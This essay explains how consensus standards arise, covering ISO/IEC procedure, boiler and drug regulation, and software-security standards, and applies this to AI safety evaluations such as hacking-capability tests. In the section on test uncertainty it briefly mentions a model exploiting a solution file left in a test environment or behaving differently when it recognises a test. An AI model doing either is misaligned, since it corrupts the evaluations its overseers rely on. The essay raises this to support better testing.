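# How consensus standards emerge in young technical fields, and what that predicts for AI safety evaluation

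## What a consensus standard is, and what one for AI safety evaluation would contain

A technical standard is a document of common rules, test methods or definitions that many organisations agree to use. Standards set the sizes of screw threads and sheets of paper, for example. New technologies usually start without them. Each manufacturer tests its products in its own way, so buyers cannot compare one firm's claims with another's. Some fields later settle on shared standards, sometimes only after decades. Safety testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is still at the early stage. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

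### Consensus without unanimity

Standards bodies are the organisations that run the drafting, comment and voting that produce a standard. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which use the word "standard" more narrowly than most people do. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A practice that most of a field follows without such approval is a de facto standard. Guidance that a government agency issues on its own authority is a separate category, and NIST distinguishes its own guidelines from standards in this way in *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026.

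Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Requiring unanimity would be impractical because any member could hold out, and the text would shrink to whatever the least willing member accepts.

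The ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026), the two bodies' common rulebook, set out how a committee handles an objection. The committee's leadership first judges whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. The leadership has a good deal of discretion, because it decides case by case whose interests count. One firm's lasting objection has little effect in an industry of several hundred manufacturers, but it might well be enough to stop a draft where a handful of companies build all the frontier models.

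### What a standard can fix

People who argue about AI standards often have different sorts of document in mind. *Types of standards*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), lists eight types. The four that matter most here concern definitions, tests, products and processes. An example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a batch of shampoo bottles that should each hold 700 ± 20 ml, can illustrate all four.

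A terminology standard defines words, for example that "net contents" means the liquid without the bottle. A test-method standard fixes how to measure, so that two laboratories get comparable results. For the shampoo, it would prescribe how many bottles an inspector takes from the batch, how to subtract the weight of the bottle, and which density to use to convert grams into millilitres. Electropedia's entry *testing standard* (2013) explicitly includes sampling and statistics in the method. The 700 ml, give or take 20, is a performance limit, and such limits usually appear in product standards. A process standard, such as ISO 9001 on quality management, governs how an organisation works without fixing what its product must achieve.

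A limit is nearly worthless without a test method, since each bottler will weigh in whatever way suits it. A method is still useful on its own, because it makes results comparable and readers can then judge them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes AI standards bodies that had concentrated on terminology and were turning to process and management, with more still to do on measurement and product testing. Even a document about testing may not supply a test method. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports on a draft that helps organisations build customised evaluations, so two companies could follow it faithfully and get results that can't be compared.

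### From proposal to revision

The details vary between standards bodies, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* identifies six main stages common to all of them. ISO and IEC can serve as representative examples. Both have worked from a single set of rules since 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

Work begins with a proposal, typically from a national standards body. The committee's participating members, which are themselves national bodies with one vote per country, normally have 12 weeks to answer. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, commit experts to the work. A working group of those experts then writes a draft. (NIST is piloting a shortcut, the "zero draft", which it prepares with public comment and then submits to a standards body at an advanced stage.)

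The draft then circulates among the committee's members for comment for at least eight weeks. The committee must respond to every comment, and new versions follow until the chair judges that consensus exists. All national bodies then vote on the result over 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 20 participating members vote for and 10 against, the draft meets the first condition, but a third of those votes are negative, so it fails unless at least ten other countries vote yes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If the text needs technical changes after this vote, a six-week vote on the final version normally follows, with the same thresholds. Publication comes within another six weeks.

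At their default lengths, these four rounds take 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing and revising drafts. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though the limit can be extended once by up to a year. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method to see whether their results agree, does not count towards the limit. This exemption matters for any future standard on AI tests, because such trials are the best evidence that a test method works.

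The committee reviews a first edition within five years and confirms, revises, amends or withdraws it. It can also start a revision earlier. An urgent need can be met with a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter document that a simple majority can approve in an eight-week ballot. The specification lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into a more permanent document.

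### Showing conformity, and being held to it

Publishing a standard does not show that anyone follows it. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, and NIST's *Conformity Assessment* uses the term for testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. Weighing the shampoo, for example, is a test. A certificate is an outside body's statement that the requirements are met, and accreditation is a check on the certifier's competence. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from CEN, one of the European standards bodies, distinguishes assessment by the maker (first party), the buyer (second party) and an independent body (third party). CEN requires its drafters to write standards that any of the three could apply.

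Little of this system exists yet for AI. NIST considers testing methods and metrics ready for standardisation, but says conformity assessment needs more scientific work first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended that the US government commission a study on designating accreditation bodies, so that certifiers apply AI standards consistently.

A consensus standard is also voluntary when it is published, but other people's decisions can make it binding. A buyer can write it into a contract, so that ignoring it is a breach. An insurer can make it a condition of cover, or charge more without it. A government agency can buy only from suppliers that comply. A court hearing a negligence claim may treat the standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, which puts pressure even on firms that never adopted it. A legislature can make the standard compulsory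 or, as in the EU, presume that whoever follows it meets the law's requirements.

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) adds treaties to these routes and points out that market forces are not enough to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices far removed from a sale. Much AI safety testing falls into this category. When someone uses a model to break into a hospital's systems and take them offline, the harm rarely falls on the other customers paying for that model, so they have little reason to write a hacking test into their contracts.

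### Safety evaluations and their three kinds

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system when asked. A behaviour evaluation, which specialists call a propensity evaluation, measures how the model tends to act, such as whether it breaks into a system unasked because that is the quickest way to finish an ordinary task. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the developer's protections hold when a malicious user tries to get around them. A model can do well on one evaluation and badly on another, so a single safety score would hide most of what a regulator needs to know.

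*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the nearest thing to an international text on such tests. The Network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The document is best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, and no standards body has approved it. It mostly covers capability tests that a computer can grade. It does not cover tests of behaviour, safeguards or AI agents (systems that use tools over many steps).

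### An example: testing a model's hacking ability

A standard for testing hacking ability would begin with the tasks. "Hacking" covers finding a flaw in software, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next undetected. The Network advises evaluators to define what they measure and to test its components separately. The tasks must also be hard enough to tell strong models apart, and secret enough that no model has trained on the answers. Because anyone can obtain a consensus standard, it would probably have to describe the kind and difficulty of the tasks and leave the tasks themselves with a custodian.

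A standard would also cover elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance before they record a result. Using identical prompts for every model can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may leave another far below its best. The Network therefore wants identical scoring but allows the prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. For a hacking test, a standard could fix the budget (hours of expert work, computing time, tools) rather than the wording of the prompts. It would also have to specify whether the model's safeguards are on. To stop evaluators from tuning their prompts to the final questions, the Network suggests trying things out on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. By that rule of thumb, 50 final tasks require roughly 170 to 250 in all.

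The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a model's reported score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its average success rate is 10%. If it gets ten independent attempts per task and a task counts as solved when any attempt works, its expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, so a standard has to specify which one to report or require both. The higher figure arguably reflects the threat better, since an attacker can usually try again.

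A standard also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the model solves 20 of 50 tasks with one attempt each. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 26% to 54%. With 500 tasks and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 36–44%. Repeating the same 50 tasks reduces the noise between runs, but not the chance that those tasks were unusually easy or hard. An interval also can't show whether the model found a solution file left in the test environment, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. The Network recommends reading transcripts to check for both, and a standard could require this.

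The threshold for concern is the performance limit, and the Network omits it, along with all interpretation of results. Laboratory work alone cannot set the threshold, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* therefore leaves the setting of safety thresholds to groups of like-minded countries rather than to a body with worldwide membership. Even an agreed threshold would need a rule for borderline cases. If it were 50%, the model above would pass on its score of 40% but fail on the upper end of its interval.

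The remaining question is who runs the test. The developer has the model, including the version without safeguards, and the computing power, but it also has the strongest interest in the outcome. An outside evaluator doesn't have that interest but depends on the developer for access. A standard that allows independent testing would therefore have to specify the minimum access an evaluator gets: which version of the model, with which settings, and for how long.

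### Four explanations of convergence

A competent committee could produce everything on that list, though parts of it await better science. People dispute why some fields agree on such a list while others keep testing privately, and there are four main explanations. The first is that accidents force agreement, because after enough visible disasters the public will no longer let each firm rely on its own tests. The second is that leading firms agree when separate practices cost them more than a common one. The third is that regulators make standards hold, because firms drift away from common rules unless the law rewards compliance or punishes violations. The fourth is that open testing produces agreement, because rival methods face public attack and the field adopts those that survive.

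## The view that accidents force agreement: steam boilers and drugs

According to the first explanation, firms keep testing their products in their own ways until something goes badly wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many industries introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents forced action. They want AI to be an exception, and would consider auditing fully successful if it made AI much safer without a catastrophe happening first.

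### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US Congress. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely independently, and policy changes when someone joins all three. A disaster briefly makes this easier. People who already have a proposal can argue that it would have prevented the deaths, while their opponents try to delay a decision until the alarm fades and the costs become clearer.

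Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, drops both and keeps only sudden events with a definite time and place. He defines a *potential* focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to the public and to elites at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until its effects have played out. Birkland had earlier suggested that such events teach policymakers about the real problem, but he now considers that theory incomplete at best. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it guarantees nothing and needs something else alongside it.

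### Steamboats, 1816–1852

American steam boilers are a good test of this view because they kept exploding for a century while the politics around them changed. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened on the *Washington* in Ohio in June 1816. A year later, a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended pressure-testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposals, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. Congress adopted both ideas 35 years later.

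In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines, but the bill did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60. By then it was clear that nobody understood why boilers burst. One popular theory was that the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded.

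The Treasury therefore paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for practical science, to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. The Institute's team heated small glass and iron boilers and blew up others in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one. Their general report of 1836 recommended inspections, minimum standards for safety devices, and penalties, but Congress was not interested.

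The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The House then relented, and the bill became law ten weeks after the explosion.

Under the U.S. Congress's 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, inspectors certified whether, in their opinion, a steamboat's boiler was sound, but the act prescribed no test. The boat's owner paid them five dollars per inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent and that the law had no measurable effect on explosions. It cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths from steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848.

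Congress tried again in August 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months (according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*). This time the law set both a test method and a pressure limit. Each year inspectors had to fill every boiler with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch iron plates, so a boiler permitted the full 110 was tested at 165. Boats with weaker boilers had to run at lower pressures. The government, rather than the owners, now paid the inspectors.

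The second law seems to have worked. In the main regression by Langlois and colleagues, explosions per person-mile after 1852 were about 65% below what the earlier trend would predict. But the rate had already fallen steeply before any effective regulation, from an average of about 0.044 explosions per million person-miles in 1825–29 to 0.009 in 1847–51. Langlois and colleagues attribute this earlier fall to better machinery and management. Accidents did bring about a useful standard, but it came 36 years after the first deadly explosion and after most of the improvement in safety.

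### Insurers, and an explosion in a shoe factory

The steamboat laws did not apply to boilers on land. By 1890 American factories and other users had about 100,000 boilers in service, and more than 2,000 had exploded in the previous decade, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, founded in 1880). Most of these explosions made only local news.

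Insurers acted before legislators did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with inspection, which gave owners a financial reason to let its inspectors in. The Hartford standards followed in 1888. A year later, the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications (Brennan, *The History of the National Board*). Manufacturers in the association therefore had a common standard 26 years before the national code, but the association could not make non-members follow it. By January 1903, its committee on uniform specifications was urging the federal steamboat inspectors to revise their boiler laws (Meier, 1903, *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*).

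On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in the Hartford company's own journal, The Locomotive, reported that the boiler had been inspected and insured since 1891, and that an inspector had pronounced it perfectly safe less than three months before the explosion.

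The inquest opened nine days after the explosion. Five experts, two from the state and three from insurance companies, agreed on the cause. The boiler's plates overlapped at the seams, and a crack could start on the hidden faces where two plates touched and grow until the joint gave way. No known test could find such a crack before it broke through. The district attorney concluded that nobody at the factory was criminally responsible and that the moral blame lay with whoever had invented this type of boiler. Because more inspection would not catch the defect, the rules would have to cover how manufacturers built boilers.

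A second shoe factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906, led the governor of Massachusetts to demand prompt action in his inaugural address. After about two years of legislative work, the state set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Ohio passed its own law in 1911. Manufacturers who sold across state lines now might have to meet different rules in each state.

ASME took up the problem the same year. Its president was Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. Invention & Technology describes a volunteer structure that brought together manufacturers, users and government agencies. Some boiler makers opposed limits on pressure, several railway managers wanted separate requirements, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his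 company. Despite these objections, ASME published the first Boiler Code, dated 1914, as a 114-page book in 1915.

ASME had no power to impose the code, so states wrote it into law one by one. South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, passed one in 2005, a hundred years after Brockton and on the twentieth attempt. In its Fall 2005 *Bulletin*, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors attributes the delay to opposition from companies that used pressure equipment and to supporters who did too little to win over legislators. A single senator could block a bill. The bill that finally passed left out pressure vessels, which had been the main point of dispute. It had already passed the Senate when an explosion killed a boiler operator, whose family then campaigned for it and helped it pass the House. Insurers still do much of the enforcement, since the South Carolina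 law accepts an insurance certificate as evidence that a boiler has passed inspection.

### A fast case: sulfanilamide

Drug regulation moved much faster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was poisonous. Its solvent, diethylene glycol, was toxic, and more than 100 people died. Federal law did not require a safety test. In June 1938, less than a year later, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the government before selling a new drug.

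The speed is a little misleading, because a bill to reform the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933. The 1938 act was also a legal mandate rather than a consensus standard. It made testing compulsory and gave a public agency the power to object, but left most of the detail of how to test for later. Brundage and colleagues note that drug makers did not have to prove their products worked until after another tragedy, in which the medicine thalidomide caused severe birth defects between 1957 and 1961.

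### Four conditions for an accident to yield a standard

These histories suggest that an accident is likely to produce a standard when its victims are visible enough for the public to care, experts agree on the cause, someone has already drafted a remedy, and a sponsor is willing and able to impose that remedy. All the accidents below had many victims, so the table compares them on the other three conditions.

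| Accident | Deaths | Agreed cause | Drafted remedy | Sponsor | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Helen McGregor*, 1830 | about 60 | no | in outline | no | a research grant |
| *Moselle*, 1838 | 151 | partly | yes, without a test method | yes | a weak law in ten weeks |
| Seven steamboats, 1851–52 | over 700 | largely | yes | yes | an effective law within months |
| *Sultana*, 1865 | over 1,500 | no | no | no | no full investigation |
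| Brockton factory, 1905 | 58 | yes | yes, since 1889 | in one state | state rules in 3 years, a national code in 10 |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | over 100 | yes | yes, since 1933 | yes | a federal law in under a year |

Whether an accident led to a standard depended surprisingly little on how many people died. The *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, was by far the deadliest of these accidents, but it exploded in the last weeks of the Civil War. According to ASME, the country was too preoccupied to care much about a full-scale investigation, and nobody ever established the cause. The Brockton explosion killed about a twenty-fifth as many people, but it led to the code that most states eventually adopted.

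Agreement on boilers took decades mainly because the conditions for it arrived one at a time. There were victims from the start, but the Franklin Institute's report, the first sound account of the causes, came only in 1836 and reached few of the people who ran boilers. Its separate printing was 500 copies. In 1849, three years before the law that worked, a government report reprinted long extracts from it in 10,000 copies. On land, a common specification was available from 1889, but no state regulated how manufacturers built boilers until after Brockton. With sulfanilamide, the conditions were all in place at once. Chemists could identify the poison, a bill was pending, and Congress could legislate for the whole country.

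The *Moselle* case shows that meeting the conditions quickly doesn't ensure a good result. Legislators in a hurry pass whatever text is available, and the 1838 text required inspectors to give an opinion without specifying how to form it. Legislators took another 14 years to fix that. It is also easy to find conditions that fit six cases after the fact, so these would deserve more confidence if they also fitted other fields, such as medical devices, where the Dalkon Shield contraceptive and the Therac-25 radiation machine both injured patients.

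### Forgotten accidents and willing firms

One objection is that this history is selective. People remember Brockton because a code followed, and forget the thousands of boiler explosions that changed nothing. Counting those, accidents are a very unreliable way to get a standard. A defender can reply that nobody claims every accident is enough, and that many small explosions may have prepared opinion for the large one. That is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute, because an accident counts as a focusing event if it leads to reform and as only a potential one if it doesn't. Birkland accepts that his theory explains events only in retrospect.

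The four conditions partly answer this objection, because people can check most of them before an accident happens. They can ask whether investigators could find the cause, whether a draft exists, and who could impose it. The practical lesson is to write the remedy early. Philadelphia's panel had sound ideas in 1817, and Congress could have used them in 1838 if anyone had turned them into a proper test.

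Aviation is a harder case for the view. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made some certification compulsory in the United States, and industry leaders championed it. Brundage and colleagues quote their belief that aeroplanes needed federal action to raise safety standards before they could reach their full commercial potential. One reply is that fear of accidents lay behind the commercial argument, since nervous passengers don't buy tickets. Another is that the rules became much stricter only after high-profile crashes, such as the 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon. Both replies have some force, but neither shows that a disaster had to come first. The prospect of losing business without common rules was enough to make aviation companies ask for them.

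The same motive partly explains the boiler code. The Brockton explosion helped boiler manufacturers get what they already wanted. They had adopted common specifications 16 years before it and were pressing for changes to the federal steamboat rules two years before it, and one of them proposed the national code.

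## The view that leading firms agree when it pays them: software security

The second explanation starts with the boiler makers before Brockton, who wanted common specifications because separate ones cost them money. It holds that a field gets a standard when its leading firms expect to earn more with one than without. Accidents and laws can change those expectations, but the content of the standard follows the firms' interests. Software security is a good test of this view because, for most of its history, hardly any law required software makers to sell secure products.

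### What a firm gains from a common standard

Compatibility is the most familiar gain, since buyers pay more for a product that works with other companies' products. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) adds that shared expectations reduce uncertainty and the cost of making deals. A firm strong enough to make everyone else adapt may not need an agreement. The paper's example is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its graphics chips, which became a de facto standard for training AI models.

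Firms in an industry also share a reputation, since customers often can't tell the careful ones from the careless. When one online shop leaks its customers' card numbers, some people stop buying online, so careful shops lose sales too. A minimum security standard for all shops protects the careful ones, though each shop would prefer the others to pay most of the cost.

Courts may treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, so the firms that write it can influence who pays when something goes wrong.

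The least respectable motive is what economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose certification costs any firm $1 million a year. A company that sells ten million copies of its program pays 10 cents a copy, while a company that sells 100,000 pays $10. The larger company may welcome the rule even though its own costs go up. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards for AI, accept that industry capture is a weakness of such standards but think good institutional design can contain it.

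### Why firms agree on some matters and fight over others

A simple game shows when these gains lead to agreement. Two firms each earn 2 if they keep separate methods. A common method earns 10 for the firm that invented it and 6 for the other. Both firms gain from either agreement, so they have good reason to settle, although they may argue for years about whose method to use. Suppose instead that one firm leads the market and earns 8 without any agreement. It would still gain if its own method became the common one, but it would lose 2 by adopting its rival's, so the firms can agree only on the leader's method.

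How much a firm gains or loses from a standard depends on what the standard covers. Few firms lose anything when everyone uses the same name for the same flaw, but a limit on how many flaws a product may contain would push some products off the market. This view therefore predicts that firms will settle fairly quickly on names and formats, resist anything that ranks their products, and be keenest on rules that somebody else has to pay for.

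### Buyers go first: the Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The first major standard in software security came from a customer, the US Department of Defense, which published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. It graded systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, which required a mathematically verified design. A C2 system, the usual commercial target, had to make each user log in individually and keep a record of what they did. Government evaluations often took years, and manufacturers kept releasing new versions in the meantime. Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, after Microsoft had released its successor, and the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection.

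European countries and Canada had their own criteria, so a company selling abroad could face several evaluations of the same product. In the 1990s the governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC published as an international standard in 1999. Participating countries agreed to recognise one another's certificates, which saved manufacturers a lot of money.

Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer states what its product protects against and pays a licensed laboratory to check. The laboratory awards a level from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly it checked the claims, not how well the product resists attack. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. Critics complained that evaluators spent much of their time on documents rather than trying to break the product, and that manufacturers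 could shop around for a lenient laboratory.

The scheme has worked better for smart cards, which are small and whose makers and evaluators share a list of known attacks. Buyers of large programs asked for a certificate, and manufacturers met that request as cheaply as they could.

### Shared names and a shared score

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. It reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected, and slowed many of them until they were useless. Administrators had no agreed place to report the attack or look for a remedy. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). In 1990 it and similar teams elsewhere formed an international body, the Forum of Incident Response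 and Security Teams (FIRST). The accident view explains this episode well, except that the accident led to an organisation and not yet to a standard.

By the late 1990s several companies were selling tools that scanned computers for known flaws, and each had its own names for them. A customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had reported the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) with 321 entries. Each entry gives a flaw an identifier with a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2026-109618. Scanner companies competed on how many flaws they could find and how quickly, so they gave up very little by using the same names.

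Rating severity was more sensitive, because a bad score embarrasses the maker of the product. Companies used their own scales until a US government advisory council commissioned the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with help from firms including Cisco, Microsoft and Symantec. The first version appeared in 2005, and FIRST has maintained the system since. CVE and CVSS were de facto standards for years before the International Telecommunication Union approved them in 2011. Disputes over individual scores continue, and a manufacturer and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, sometimes score the same flaw differently.

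### Working out a score of 9.8

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, which is still in wide use, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Seven of the answers have numerical weights. Here are the answers for a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server from anywhere on the internet:

| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
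| How complex is the attack? | low | 0.77 |
| What account does the attacker need? | none | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something, such as click a link? | no | 0.85 |
| How much secret information can leak? | high | 0.56 |
| How much data can the attacker alter? | high | 0.56 |
| How badly can the attacker disrupt the service? | high | 0.56 |

The eighth question is whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. Here it does not, and that answer determines which version of the formula to use.

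The first four weights give the exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. The other three give the impact: 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87. The sum is 9.76, and CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.8. The score would drop to 8.8 if a user had to click a link first, or to 7.2 if the attacker instead needed an administrator's account.

The decimal place suggests more precision than the method has, because the weights come from experts' judgements of severity, not from records of attacks. The result is also only a base score, which leaves out how many computers run the software, what those computers are for, and whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CVSS has additional questions on some of these points, but published scores usually omit them. A 7.2 flaw that criminals are already exploiting in a hospital's records system is more urgent than a 9.8 flaw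 on an idle test machine.

In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared CVSS scores with records of real attacks and found that fixing flaws because they had high scores was about as good as choosing them at random. Two later tools are meant to help with that choice: a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and a FIRST model that estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days.

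A score for a single flaw can also fail to reflect what attackers can do by combining several. Brandefense's *wp2shell wordpress rce analysis* describes two 2026 flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, that attackers could combine to take over a site. One scores 9.8 in the NVD, whose description covers the whole combination. The other scores 5.9, and that number alone doesn't show that the flaw was part of a complete takeover.

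### Microsoft after the worms of 2001

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software in under 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, told customers hit by both worms to immediately look into replacing the software.

In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that security should take priority over new features. The company then halted work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took training and reviewed code. In 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month, and in 2004 it made a set of secure development practices compulsory for most of its products. Microsoft published these practices and other firms copied them, so they became something of a de facto standard.

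The worms were a shock, so this case also fits the accident view. But no legislature acted, and Microsoft had suffered embarrassing flaws before. The change came when large customers had a reason to leave. Because Microsoft had most of the market, it had the most to lose from a reputation for insecure software.

### The card companies merge their rules

By the early 2000s Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran a security programme for businesses that handled their cards. A shop that accepted all five faced five overlapping sets of demands. In December 2004 the companies merged these demands into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they founded a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements. For example, a shop must restrict access to card data and encrypt card numbers that it sends over public networks, using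 ciphers from established encryption standards. The council also phased out WEP, a broken method of securing wireless networks.

The card companies enforce the standard through contracts with banks, which in turn have contracts with merchants. A merchant that suffers a breach while breaking the rules can face penalties and have to pay part of the cost of fraud and replacement cards. Large merchants need an annual assessment, while small ones usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. In 2009 retailers complained to Congress that the card companies were making merchants pay for the payment system's weaknesses. Merchants can comment on drafts, but the card companies control the council, so PCI DSS falls well short of the balanced consensus that ISO requires.

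It is hard to tell whether PCI DSS reduced breaches. Verizon, which investigated many of them, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when attackers got in. Low compliance overall can't explain this on its own. In 2019, only about 28% of the organisations in Verizon's data were fully compliant. At that rate, if compliance gave no protection, the chance of finding no compliant company among 20 victims would be 0.72²⁰, or about 0.1%.

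Hindsight explains more, because investigators judge compliance after the breach, when they know where to look, and after almost any successful attack they can find some requirement that the victim missed. Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in 2008, and then discovered that thieves had taken data from about 130 million cards. Visa removed the company from its list of compliant firms only after that discovery. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, two months before attackers began stealing 40 million card numbers. The controls probably help, but an annual certificate is weak evidence that they are working on any particular day.

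A later liability rule had clearer results. From October 2015, US shops without chip readers generally had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit chip cards. About three years later, Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by roughly three-quarters at shops with the readers. Fraudsters also moved to online purchases, where chips don't help.

### Deadlines for disclosing flaws

Software makers usually want time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. In the 1990s many researchers concluded that makers fixed nothing without publicity, so they posted full details on public mailing lists. The two sides gradually settled on what is now called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the maker has a limited time to produce a fix before the details come out. The CERT at Carnegie Mellon adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero research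 team chose 90 days in 2014. That year ISO and IEC published a standard on disclosure. Governments are still working on the subject. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reports joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

The incumbents accepted these deadlines, which they would not have chosen, because researchers could publish anyway and 90 days' notice was better than none. In the game above, outsiders had made going without an agreement worse for a leading firm.

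### SolarWinds and the turn to law

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden a back door in an update to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the update. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Coordinated disclosure and severity scores offered little protection, because customers had let the attackers in by installing an official update.

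In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told NIST to set out secure practices for developing software that the government buys. NIST responded with the Secure Software Development Framework, whose current edition dates from February 2022. It advises producers to protect the systems on which they build software, review their code, and prepare to respond to flaws. It resembles a process standard and sets no limit on the number or severity of flaws in the product. The framework drew heavily on practices that Microsoft and other companies had already published.

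The government then required its software suppliers to attest that they followed these practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that requirement as too burdensome and let each agency decide what to ask for. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), based on a workshop on this history, concludes more generally that security standards need to change in small steps as threats change.

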